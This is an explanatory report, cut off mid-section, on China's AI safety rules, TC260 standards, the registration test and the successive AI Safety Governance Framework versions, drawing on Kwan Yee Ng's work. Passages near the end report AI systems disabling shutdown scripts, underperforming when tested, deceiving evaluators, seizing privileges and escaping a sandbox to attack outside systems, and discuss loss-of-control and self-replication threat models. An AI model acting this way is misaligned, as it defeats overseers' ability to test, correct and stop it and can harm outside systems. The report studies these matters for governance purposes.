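# Kwan Yee Ng on China's AI safety commitments and governance frameworks

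## Who is Kwan Yee Ng, and how does she describe China's system of AI rules?

Kwan Yee Ng is an AI governance researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that studies and promotes AI safety in China. Much of her public work explains Chinese AI policy to people outside the country. China has no single AI statute. Party leaders set a direction, regulators write binding rules for particular kinds of AI, standards committees publish technical documents, and provinces issue their own policies. Three texts deal most directly with safety. The Interim Measures of July 2023 are binding rules on generative AI services for the public. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee first issued in 2024, is not binding. The third text is a set of voluntary AI Safety Commitments that 17 Chinese companies endorsed in December 2024.

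Ng has a bachelor's degree in international relations from the London School of Economics and a master's from Peking University. Before Concordia, she was a research fellow at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute and then worked at Peking University with the international relations scholar Wang Jisi. These details come from *Kwan Yee Ng*, a biography from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, where she is also a research affiliate. She is senior program manager at Concordia and handles its dealings with the United Nations, the global AI summits and "Track II" dialogues, which are unofficial talks between experts from different countries. The Oxford biography gives her job title in text that seems to date from 2024, and the Singapore Conference on AI's *Kwan Yee NG* (2025) also gives it for April 2025.

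She has also been in the writing group for all three editions of the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the science that governments requested at the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023 and that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. The editions are the interim one, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024); the first full one, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025); and the second full one, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). The 2026 edition lists lead writers, chapter leads and core writers above the writing group, and still gives her affiliation as Concordia. She was not among the writers of the October 2025 update by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2025*. Her membership is evidence of her standing in the field, but her opinions can't be inferred from the report, because the contributor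 lists do not show who wrote which passages and each edition carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of individual members of the group.

The main written source for those is *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a 107-slide report that she wrote with her colleague Jason Zhou and with Brian Tse, Concordia's founder and chief executive. It came out on 14 May 2024 and updated a first edition from October 2023. Five days earlier, she and Tse had discussed it on a podcast, Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). Ng said on the podcast that after the launch of ChatGPT, some influential voices had described AI as a zero-sum race and argued that China did not care about the risks or was unlikely to act on them. She asked how much China cares about risks from frontier AI, and whether it will "take any meaningful actions to address these concerns".

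Whether China is concerned about AI safety and whether it is acting on that concern are separate questions, and evidence on one can be weak evidence on the other. A minister's speech about keeping AI under human control bears on concern, but it takes a rule or a budget line to show action. The findings of Zhou, Ng and Tse split roughly along that line. They counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on frontier safety in the six months before publication, up from six a month in the preceding seven months, and China had signed the Bletchley Declaration, which calls for more such research. But the government had issued no new binding rules on frontier AI in the same six months, and the authors called companies' internal governance "largely a black box".

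### What counts as AI safety

The three authors took their definition of "frontier AI" from the Bletchley summit. It covers the most capable general-purpose models (their 2024 examples were GPT-3.5 and Llama 2) and narrow systems in dangerous fields, such as models for bioengineering. It excludes AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as a low-risk narrow system, and GPT-3 as too weak. The authors also left out lethal autonomous weapons to keep to non-military risks.

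The line between safety and security was harder to draw, because the Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) covers both. Zhou, Ng and Tse use "AI safety" to mean protection against broadly harmful consequences of AI systems, through accidents or misuse, and "AI security" to mean protection of the systems themselves from attack and compromise. They write about safety, so they exclude the protection of model weights against theft, the security of training data and the guarding of data centres. Some topics belong to both, and they count these as safety problems, including models that help somebody mount a cyberattack or make a chemical weapon and models that fail under adversarial attack. Where the meaning of a Chinese text is unclear, they write "safety/security". Jeffrey Ding, who translates Chinese writing on AI, does the same in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*.

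This matters because an English reader who sees "AI safety" in a translated Chinese document is likely to think of runaway systems or engineered pathogens, when the drafters may have meant banned political content or leaked data. For example, a committee of the AI Industry Alliance of China (AIIA), a government-backed industry body, published an "AI safety benchmark" that deals mostly with data security and content security, the latter meaning whether a model's output stays within Chinese political, legal and social rules. The benchmark also tests for two signs of AI "consciousness", one of them "anti-humanity tendencies". Anyone counting Chinese safety benchmarks has to decide whether to include it. Concordia's own 2024 report is inconsistent, calling the committee behind the benchmark the "Safety and Security Governance Committee" on one slide and the "AI Safety Governance Committee" on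 another.

### From party guidance to local policy

In *AI Policy in China*, a short talk she gave in October 2024, Ng sorted Chinese policy into layers, from harder measures to softer ones. The Spring 2024 report has five such layers, including ethics review, which the talk leaves out.

Guidance from the party and state leadership is at the top. "Hard" is an odd word for it, since no company can breach a speech or a work report, but ministries act on it, and Ng describes the binding rules as the administration's response to directives from above. The government's 2024 work report, for instance, launched an "AI+" initiative to spread the use of AI through the economy. It did not mention large models or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. Zhou, Ng and Tse concluded in May 2024, from this and from leaders' visits to laboratories, that the leadership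 was pushing both development and safety/security, with no apparent focus on frontier risks.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online services and AI, has led most of the country's binding AI regulation. This includes rules for recommendation algorithms, rules for "deep synthesis" (deepfakes), and the Interim Measures for generative AI. Developers must register a generative AI service with the authorities and assess its safety before offering it to the public. The register lists Baidu's ERNIE Bot and Zhipu AI's ChatGLM under 31 August 2023, and at least 117 generative AI products had been registered by spring 2024. Ng thinks these rules have so far served social stability and data security, but that regulators could use the same tools to address frontier risks if they came to worry about them.

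The third layer is ethics review. China set up national science and technology ethics reviews for AI in 2023, but by the following spring almost no information had emerged about how companies and research institutes carry them out. The most direct information from a company came from Ni Xingjun, a senior vice president of Ant Group, who said that nearly 20% of the technical staff on its large models worked on ethics. The authors note that this figure is hard to verify.

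China's voluntary AI standards have more influence in practice than their legal status suggests. The main body that writes them is TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee. In February 2024 it issued a document on generative AI security under which a provider should check at least 4,000 samples from its training data and find at least 96% of them compliant. The document is not law, but Ng says the self-assessments required by the binding rules largely follow it, so a developer who ignored it would be taking a risk with registration. In May the report called the document China's first national standard on generative AI security. Ng corrected this in her October talk, describing it as a technical document that TC260 was still turning into a national standard, which would carry more authority.

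Two other bodies, the AIIA and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), work close to the standards process. Four central government departments oversee the AIIA, which drafts its own standards, including a framework for AI risk management. CAICT is a think tank under the industry ministry. It works closely with the AIIA, and some of its former leaders have gone on to government posts. The people in these institutions overlap. The CAICT study that ChinAI translated had four authors, with affiliations at CAICT, the AIIA, the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security. Concordia's newsletter AI Safety in China reported that when a new AI safety standards group held its first meeting in March 2026, one of its vice-chairs came from CAICT.

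Local policy is the last layer. By October 2024, Concordia had found six provincial-level governments with policies on AGI or large models, including the three main AI hubs of Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong. Beijing's city government issued the first in May 2023. These policies mainly promote development, but some also contain provisions on safety testing, ethics or early warning of risks. Ng pays attention to these provisions because China often tries a policy in the provinces before adopting it nationally. They may never become national policy, however, and she does not cite a frontier safety measure that has.

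### The Third Plenum and the national AI law

In July 2024, two months after the Spring 2024 report found little interest in frontier safety among top leaders, the resolution of the Third Plenum of the party's Central Committee proposed oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI. Plenums take place once or twice a year and set the government's strategic direction, so their documents are among the most authoritative signs of what leaders think. Ng put at least as much weight on the official study materials, which were co-edited by Xi Jinping and other members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's top decision-making body. The materials call for forward-looking prevention and for reducing the risks as far as possible. They treat AI as a matter of public safety and national security, alongside cybersecurity, biological security and natural disasters, and refer favourably to the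 EU's AI legislation, the international safety summits and some American safety standards.

Ng called this "one of the strongest public signals we've seen" that top leaders are concerned about AI safety, but added that it remained to be seen how officials would carry it out. Both points seem right. The resolution lists AI with pandemics and earthquakes, which suggests that leaders see it as a source of low-probability, high-damage events for which a state prepares in advance. But the list also includes cybersecurity, and the resolution's word *anquan* can mean security as well as safety, so the passage could also be read as a promise of tighter information control. The best evidence against that reading is the favourable mention of the safety summits, which dealt with frontier risks.

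Ng was more guarded about the national AI law. The government announced plans for one in June 2023, and two groups of scholars then wrote their own drafts. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences led one group, and Zhang Linghan, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, led the other, whose draft is available in English as Zhang and Yang's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*. Both drafts contain special requirements for models above a certain size and exemptions for open-source AI. Neither has official status, though officials from the CAC and from the legislature's legal commission attended a meeting on Zhang's draft. Ng also pointed to a speech in which a senior official of the National People's Congress, the legislature, seemed to prefer flexible use of existing rules and local trials to immediate national legislation. She took it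 as a hint that policymakers might move step by step.

So far they have. At the start of November 2026 China still had no nationwide AI statute, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), published under a headline about faster work on "foundational, comprehensive" AI legislation. The government had promised much the same in May in the preface to its annual legislative plan, but none of the plan's 14 draft laws is on AI, according to the translation in China IP Law Update's *China State Council's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026). Zhang denies that the project has stalled. In essays that AI Safety in China summarised, she argues that lawmakers are moving towards changing many statutes, such as the Road Traffic Safety Law, instead of rushing to pass a single one.

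### Concordia's own position

Concordia takes part in the system it describes. It advises on policy in China and holds the seat of deputy chief expert on the AIIA's safety committee. At the end of their slides, Zhou, Ng and Tse state that no government or political group funds Concordia or is affiliated with it. They disclose that it has taken consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore, but say none of this work was related to the report. They don't name the companies or give the sums.

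Concordia hosts forums with Chinese laboratories and sits on an industry committee, so its staff can learn which working groups are active and which exist mainly on paper, and can tell when a phrase in a policy document is new. Very little of this is visible from Washington or London. But Concordia sometimes assesses organisations it has ties to. Its 2024 report describes the AIIA committee on which it has a seat as the most active on frontier safety, and the companies whose practices it reviews may include its clients. Concordia also exists partly to promote international cooperation on AI safety, so it has reason to hope that the answer to Ng's question is yes, and because it works in Beijing, it needs to stay on speaking terms with officials there.

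None of this makes the analysis wrong, and a good part of it runs against those interests. The same authors wrote that DeepSeek's paper on its V2 model lacked concrete safety measures, and that influential industry associations cared more about content and data security than about frontier risks. Most of the documents they cite are public, so anyone who reads Chinese can check them. Outsiders cannot as easily check Ng's sense of what officials intend, and her access and her interests are hardest to separate there.

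Ng's Spring 2024 report, podcast and October talk all date from the same six months of 2024. Concordia has kept publishing since, and released a new *State of AI Safety in China* in July 2026, but Gabriel Wagner and Erik Lindblad are named on that announcement and on most of the year's signed posts in AI Safety in China.

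## Can China's generative AI rules be turned on catastrophic risks?

Ng suggested in October 2024 that regulators could use the registration of generative AI to address catastrophic risks. Whether they could depends on whom the rules cover, what the self-assessment measures, and what regulators have done since.

### Whom the rules bind

In July 2023, the CAC and six other Chinese central government bodies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which took effect on 15 August. The measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China, including through a programming interface. Providers must uphold "Core Socialist Values", prevent discrimination, and respect privacy and intellectual property. When they find illegal content, they must stop it, retrain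 the model and report it to the authorities.

The exemptions matter more for catastrophic risk. Under Article 2, the rules do not cover companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI, as long as they do not offer it to the mainland public. A company can therefore train a powerful model, test it and use it internally without registering anything. Article 17 further narrows the duty to register to services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". This criterion concerns influence over the public, not the model's capabilities. A popular chatbot clearly has to be registered, but a model that designs proteins for a few paying laboratories probably does not, even if it is dangerous.

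The CAC's April 2023 draft was stricter than the final rules. It had no exemption for unreleased models, required a security assessment of every service offered to the public, and made providers guarantee that their training data was true and accurate. Companies and legal scholars objected during the comment period that no developer could guarantee this, and the final text requires only "effective measures" to improve the data. The same revision added the exemption for research and internal use, so a regulator who wanted to test unreleased models would have to withdraw a concession to industry.

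Officials do have some power after launch. Article 19 lets them inspect a provider and require it to explain its training data, labelling rules and algorithms. Penalties come mostly from other laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law. Where those laws don't cover a violation, officials can issue warnings, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service.

### How a service gets registered

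The process begins with the developer, which compiles a library of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords and several banks of test questions. It then samples its training data, tests its model on the questions and writes up the results. It may hire an outside assessor for this work. If it does the work itself, its legal representative and the people in charge of the safety and legal parts of the assessment must sign the report.

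The developer then applies through its local cyberspace office. According to AI Safety in China, which drew on a Chinese consultancy and other analysts, officials get access to the model before release to check its performance themselves. The application needs approval from the provincial office and then the national one. The newsletter says the process resembles licensing, which seems fair because, although Article 17 requires only an assessment and a filing, in practice a developer cannot launch until both offices have approved.

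An app that only calls a registered model goes through a lighter procedure with the local office. Full registrations rose from at least 117 in spring 2024 to 302 by the end of that year. By 31 October 2026 the total had reached 1,245 services, with another 955 apps under the lighter procedure, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's periodic notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Some 133 of the services were new in September and October, including three that run on phones and one that offers human-like interaction.

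### What the self-assessment measures

The assessment follows TC260's February 2024 technical document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which lists 31 risks in five categories. Eight are classed as violations of socialist values, from inciting subversion to promoting violence and pornography. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial wrongs such as leaking trade secrets, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as privacy. The last two, inaccurate and unreliable answers, apply to services in sensitive fields such as medicine and critical infrastructure.

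For each part of the test there is a minimum sample and a pass mark:

| What the developer tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96% free of all 31 risks |
| Training data, checked with keywords and classifiers | 10% of the data | At least 98% free of all 31 risks |
| Answers to questions designed to bring out the risks | 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
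| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions from a bank of 500 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions from a bank of 500 | Refuses no more than 5% |

The last row prevents a developer from passing by making its model decline everything political, because the questions that a model should answer include some on China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs". A developer that misses one of the marks can still report that it has "partially met" the requirements, with an explanation and a plan for meeting the rest. Officials then decide what to do.

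In its only sentence on catastrophic risks, TC260 tells providers to "pay close attention to the long-term risks" of generative AI, to be cautious about systems that may be able to deceive humans, replicate themselves or modify themselves, and to focus on the use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. It provides no test for these risks. The sentence is in chapter 4, and the self-assessment covers only chapters 5 to 8, so a provider could ignore these risks and still truthfully report that it had met every requirement.

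The successor is the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a recommended national standard in force since 1 November 2025. It keeps the same 31 risks and pass marks and adds provisions on hidden backdoors in models and on models that run on users' devices, but it omits the sentence on long-term risks. Ng had said in her talk that the first draft, from May 2024, did not specify such risks, and she left open whether the final version would.

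The drafters may have had an innocent reason for dropping the subject. For each requirement, the standard sets out an evaluation method, an expected result and a rule for judging compliance, and it is hard to see how to do that for an instruction to pay attention. But they could have written a testable requirement and chose not to. The drafters included staff from Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek, so some of the companies assessed under the standard helped write it.

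### Ng's argument and her bioweapons example

The list of 31 risks supports Ng's premise about what the rules have been used for so far. She used biological weapons as an example of how regulators could redirect the registry and the self-assessment. If regulators became concerned about AI that helps people develop such weapons, she said, they "could plausibly ask" developers to test for that too and to submit the results when they register.

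She said regulators could do this, but did not predict that they would. The legal text supports her. The central government requires assessments "in accordance with relevant state provisions" and does not fix their content. Article 4 of the Interim Measures already bans content that endangers national security, and Article 16 calls on ministries to write more specific rules for different types and grades of service. Regulators would therefore not need a new law or an amendment to add a bioweapons test for services that already have to register. TC260 could write one into a standard, and the CAC could reject applications that lacked the results. The new provisions on backdoors show that the drafters can extend the standard when they see a problem. The test would also affect apps from companies that did not take it, because hundreds of apps run on models that somebody else has registered.

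However, adding a worthwhile test would be much harder than adding a risk to the list. Suppose TC260 made help with biological weapons the 32nd risk and changed nothing else. Outside the first two categories, the question bank needs only 20 questions per risk. A random draw of 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 would then contain about ten on biological weapons. A model that gave dangerous answers to all ten would lose one percentage point, and could fail another 90 questions and still pass.

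An average like this makes sense for offensive or discriminatory content, where the harm grows roughly with the number of bad answers. But a single useful answer about bioweapons could contribute to mass deaths if it reached a malicious user, so a bioweapons test would need a separate and probably very strict pass mark.

The test questions would also have to change. The current test mostly measures whether a model produces forbidden content when asked. For biological weapons, regulators would also want to know what the model can do, because many of China's strongest models have open weights, and people who download them can train them to stop refusing. Measuring capability requires different methods, such as giving the model a long practical task or comparing how far people get on a problem with and without its help.

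The CAC would need biologists to judge the results, either on its own staff or at an institute it trusts, because a reviewer who can recognise banned political content can't necessarily tell whether a laboratory protocol would work. It would also have to restrict access to the questions, since a good set of questions about making pathogens is itself hazardous. And it could hardly ask more than a thousand providers to compile their own. Testing only the few most capable models would make more sense, and the provision for different grades of service seems to allow it.

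Coverage is the hardest problem to fix. Registration comes just before a public launch, so it misses models that companies use only internally, and it probably misses specialised biological tools too. It is also unclear whether publishing a model's weights counts as providing a service, because the definition of a provider includes programming interfaces but does not mention downloads. Changing the standard would not close these gaps, because they come from the scope of the Interim Measures. A model can also do damage before its public release. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

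Ng's example works for a chatbot that gives the public dangerous help, but much less well for loss of control, where the danger may come from a system the public has never used.

### What has happened since

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026; first posted November 2025) contains the most detailed plan for doing what Ng described. (The first author is James Zhang, not the Zhang Linghan who drafted an AI law.) It proposes that regulators add two conditions for registration. A developer would have to pass tests for dangerous capabilities, possibly using the suite that the Shanghai AI Laboratory has already built. It would also have to maintain a frontier safety policy, a document in which it names dangerous capabilities that its models do not yet have and commits to the safeguards it will add if they acquire them.

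The plan fits the existing procedure because developers already have to submit both documents and test results, which supports Ng's view that the tools are adaptable. But two of Zhang and colleagues' arguments that regulators would accept the plan are weak. They cite the February 2024 sentence on long-term risks as a precedent, although the drafters of the national standard had since left it out. They also take the standard's numerical pass marks as a sign that regulators are willing to impose "capability-based" standards, but those marks are based on counts of unacceptable outputs, not on capabilities. They accept that current measures are aimed mainly at content and security, and that their proposal would rely on companies to audit themselves honestly.

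Legislation has not filled the gap. China added a clause on AI to its Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, but *AI Safety in China #23* noted that the clause created no new legal requirements.

There is better evidence that officials are becoming concerned, which was the condition in Ng's argument. Xi Jinping's speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 contained his first known reference to loss of control specifically over AI, according to DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments from Stanford University. However, *Forum* casts doubt on whether this shows concern about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. On 10 September, Concordia AI published a newsletter by Gabriel Wagner and Erik Lindblad headlined "China's AI regulator flags loss-of-control and AIxBio risks". The AIxBio risks are very close to the example Ng had chosen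 two years earlier.

A regulator can flag a risk without testing for it. When the CAC published its registration figures in November, it still tied the duty to register to public opinion and social mobilisation, and it mentioned no new test. A routine notice would be an unlikely place to announce a major policy change, so this is only weak evidence that no change is under way.

*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), written for the Asia Society, describes foreign observers' different impressions of the Shanghai conference. Alvin Wang Graylin found that the authorities were still mainly interested in information security and content. People close to the regulators told him that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information, and leading Chinese labs generally treated it as a matter of compliance. He expected proposals about loss of control to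 make no progress, but thought officials might work with other countries against the misuse of AI in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry. If he is right, Ng chose the more promising kind of catastrophic risk for her example. However, he visited before the September newsletter, and he was reporting private conversations that nobody else can check.

Paul Triolo, who attended the same conference, thought the Chinese understanding of safety was beginning to widen. He drew largely on evidence from research institutes, while Graylin drew on evidence from regulators and companies, so they could both be right. Triolo was especially impressed by the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which trains large models and so has the engineers and equipment to evaluate other developers' models. But he saw little public evidence that the lab has the legal authority to demand access to a company's model before release,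 or that its findings automatically affect whether a model is approved. The CAC has both powers, but its test doesn't require any questions about biological weapons.

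## What does China's AI Safety Governance Framework say, and what has followed from it?

The registration test has no questions on biological weapons or loss of control, but TC260, the committee that wrote the test, covered both in its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), released on 9 September 2024. The Framework was meant to put into practice the Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of principles Xi Jinping had announced a year earlier. The CAC guided the work, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The Framework is not law and carries no penalties. TC260 addressed it to governments, companies, research institutes and individuals, at home and abroad, hoping to build a consensus.

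### What the first version said

Version 1.0 of TC260's framework sorts risks by source. Inherent risks come from the technology itself and include biased algorithms, poisoned training data and software backdoors. Application risks come from how people use it and range from leaked information to crime and "cognitive warfare". The framework pairs these risks with technical countermeasures. It also sets out measures for government and industry, along with advice for developers, service providers and users.

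The framework lists weapons under application risks. TC260 wrote that AI could greatly reduce the skill a non-expert needs to design, make or use missiles and nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and that it could find and exploit software vulnerabilities automatically. As countermeasures, TC260 recommended that developers keep sensitive data on such weapons out of their training data, restrict functions that people might abuse, and be able to trace what their systems are ultimately used for.

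Loss of control is the last of the ethical risks. TC260 did not rule out that a future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. The countermeasure here is much weaker. TC260 said that AI systems in key sectors, such as critical infrastructure, should have effective emergency controls. That would help if a system malfunctioned in a power station, but not if it had already copied itself to servers elsewhere.

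TC260 proposed registering AI systems whose computing and reasoning abilities pass a certain threshold, but regulators did not adopt the measure. The current criterion for registration is influence over public opinion, so a capability threshold could have brought in powerful models that the public never uses.

### What Ng made of it

Ng discussed the Framework in her October 2024 talk, six weeks after its release. She said it dealt extensively with frontier risks, and she showed the passage on AI becoming uncontrollable. She said it "could be some indication about how standards bodies in China are thinking", but that it remained to be seen whether these concerns would reach final standards. Concordia's newsletter *AI Safety in China #17* had similarly described the Framework as giving frontier risks "substantial treatment".

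"Extensively" is an overstatement, because most of version 1.0 is about familiar problems such as bias, data leaks and unreliable answers. But Ng was right to treat the passage as a signal, since it was the first explicit loss-of-control scenario in a Chinese AI safety framework. She was also right to be careful about what would follow, because TC260, the committee behind the framework, had left such risks out of its draft national standard. TC260 can easily name a risk in a document that nobody has to follow, but putting it into a standard means agreeing on a test that companies then have to pass.

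### From a future scenario to present incidents

TC260 has issued a new version every September. Version 2.0, of 15 September 2025, kept the structure of the first. *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, lists the main changes as a finer classification of risks and new principles for grading them. TC260 added a third category of risk for wider effects on society, including on jobs and ethics. It also explained how weapons knowledge might escape control: models absorb the basic theory from their training data, can look up more, and could pass it on to terrorists.

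The loss-of-control scenario also became more specific. TC260 now described a sudden, unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, after which an AI system might acquire resources, replicate itself and seek power. "Trusted application, preventing loss of control" became one of the Framework's governing principles. An expert commentary on the CAC's website later explained that it was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

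Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer, who study Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, saw growing concern about loss of control in version 2.0. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025), they also drew attention to the abuse of open-source models, an awkward subject for China because its leading developers publish the weights of many of their best models.

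Version 3.0 followed on 14 September 2026. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the drafters included the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, the CAC's own data and technology centre, research institutes and companies. The biggest change is the attention to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) has separate sections under application risks for agents and for embodied AI, meaning robots and other machines that act in the physical world. A nine-page appendix explains how to manage the risks of agents.

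The framework also says that models have already behaved dangerously. It lists taking system privileges without permission, deceiving evaluators, hiding abilities and refusing users' instructions among the inherent risks of models. A box gives examples from industry reports, in which some models disabled a shutdown script to continue a task and others deliberately did worse once they detected that they were being tested. Others broke out of a test environment to improve their scores and attacked real systems outside. TC260 names no companies, but the last example closely resembles the OpenAI model's attack on Hugging Face that summer.

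This matters for Ng's question because engineers can test for these behaviours. They can give a model a task, send it a shutdown command and record what it does, which is much easier than setting a pass mark for whether an AI might one day compete with humans for power. TC260 still lists escape from human control among the wider effects on society, and the preface says that AI has begun to show signs of recursive self-improvement, at a speed and in a direction that people may not be able to predict or control.

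TC260 criticizes both open and closed models. Users can strip the safeguards from an open model, and its developer can't repair every copy. With closed models, outsiders can hardly audit safeguards that a single company designs. The list of risks still includes foreign export controls that cut off China's supply of chips and software. Few Western researchers would file these under AI safety, but the Chinese word *anquan* is broader. The general principles make innovation and development the "first priority", and the drafters want regulators to give companies supervised trial spaces in which mistakes are tolerated.

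### What became a standard

Two years after Ng's talk, China appears to have a plan for standards on loss of control, but no finished standard or public draft devoted to that risk.

The plan goes back to January 2025, when TC260 circulated a draft standards system, a map of the AI safety standards it wanted, with 24 entries. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* reported that these plans included frontier risks. China's first national standards on AI security, finalized a few months later, left them out. *AI Safety in China* noted that these standards dealt with current harms, as the drafts had. The drafters dropped the sentence on long-term risks in this round.

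On 22 September 2025, a week after releasing version 2.0, TC260 published a practice guide on how organisations should classify AI emergencies, grade their severity and respond. The guide could help an organisation judge how serious an incident was if an AI system escaped. But *AI Safety in China #23* found that it does not explicitly address frontier risks, so organisations following it would have only a general procedure for the kind of emergency that the Framework describes.

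The next document was TC260's *人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026), a draft guide to using AI safely that the committee released for comment in January. Its drafters came from two state banks, from data centres under the health, education and emergency ministries, and from companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. This group is better suited to advise on AI in hospitals and banks than on models that hide their abilities from evaluators, although it did include a Shanghai AI research centre.

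The standards work has come closest to addressing loss of control in its treatment of agents. In 2026 TC260 set up a working group for AI safety and published a 90-page report on the safety and security of agents. The report covers what an agent perceives, plans, remembers and does, and identifies 11 threats. Most are near-term problems such as data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another. However, Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* points out that the proposed measures include limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which suggests some concern about human control. The report is research, though measures like these could be turned into a standard.

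In May 2026 the CAC and other bodies also issued joint guidelines on AI agents, instructing developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk and say that users should keep the final decision over what an agent does on its own. They go further than anything in the registration test, and they came from the regulator itself. But the instruction to improve is hard to enforce until someone specifies how much improvement is enough.

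Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology centre, which helped to draft version 3.0, says that compliance testing for AI is incomplete. In *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report by the state media outlet CNR, he says that China still lacks routine professional tests for poisoned training data, for backdoors in open-source components and for the strength of a model's safeguards. These are older and easier problems than loss of control. If routine tests for them don't exist yet, a test for whether a model will resist being shut down is probably some way off. In the same report, Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies describes a system that combines companies' self-assessments with outside verification and spot checks by regulators. That would be a real improvement on self-assessment alone, but only if there were established tests for the outside verifiers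 to use.

Not everyone in the system thinks loss of control is urgent. CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, ranked it as a medium-to-low priority in a November 2025 report, two months after TC260 had made preventing it a governing principle. CAICT may think the danger is real but put the problems companies face today first, which would be reasonable for a body that advises industry. But CAICT also supplied a vice-chair of the new working group, so its priorities could affect what the group takes up. A report for the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, took a graver view, warning of risks to "even human survival" and discussing loss of control as AI approaches superintelligence. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* notes that researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the University of Cambridge led the report, with about 40 contributors from China and abroad,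 so it is weaker evidence of official thinking than a TC260 text.

AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (early November 2026) summarised reports, including one from Bloomberg, that China was preparing a broad set of standards, partly to address the possibility of AI escaping human control. The reports gave no timetable.

### A preview of regulation or a substitute for it?

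Sheehan and Singer called version 2.0 a "standards roadmap", which implies that it shows where Chinese rules are heading. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, a commentary on the same version, focuses more on bureaucratic politics and argues that the CAC maintains its influence through the yearly updates, using TC260's technical expertise. If so, a new version can serve the CAC's interests even if no law or standard follows.

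The record on agents supports Carnegie's reading. TC260 adopted the principle of preventing loss of control in September 2025, and eight months later the CAC and its partners had guidelines on agents that applied it. There has been much less follow-through on weapons. TC260 has described how AI could help people make them since 2024, yet the national standard for generative AI has no test for this. The proposal to register systems above a capability threshold has had no more follow-through. As a roadmap, the Framework has been a fair guide to which subjects officials will take up, but it has been poor at indicating when, or whether, they will require anything.

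Geopolitechs also expected the CAC to concentrate on domestic rules while a new World AI Cooperation Organization represented China and its allies abroad. Version 3.0 fits that forecast, since TC260 names the organisation as a platform for international cooperation. The Framework also has a foreign audience. TC260 publishes it in Chinese and English, and China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) told English-speaking readers that "the Chinese government" had issued it. Gabriel Wagner covered version 3.0 for AI Safety in China on 23 September, under a headline about what it "tells us before Xi meets Trump".

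The two readings are compatible, since a document without legal force can still affect companies. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in a television interview that regulators can use the Framework as a ruler to measure companies against (华侨网, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). A company that expects an inspection therefore has a reason to follow it, much as developers followed TC260's February 2024 document because their registration depended on it. Unlike the Framework, the 2024 document included numbers that let developers tell whether they had passed.

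A speaker on the May 2026 ChinaTalk podcast episode *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* thought that AI safety had risen much higher on Beijing's agenda but that officials "haven't made up their mind on what they think of it". Such indecision would explain why TC260 can revise its list of dangers every year while the tests lag so far behind, because the CAC, the industry ministry and the companies don't have to agree on what to do about a danger before it is added to the list.

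## How do Chinese companies' safety commitments compare with those of Western labs?

Zhou, Ng and Tse reviewed China's leading developers in May 2024 and found that the companies disclosed how they aligned their models and controlled content, but reported no tests for frontier risks. That month, 16 companies from around the world signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul. Each promised to publish a framework with risk thresholds and to say what it would do if a model reached one. The deadline was the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

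Zhipu AI, now called Z.AI, was the only Chinese company to sign at the summit. The organisers had approached others, according to Singer's *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025). By spring 2025, Concordia AI counted three Chinese signatories.

### What 17 Chinese companies promised

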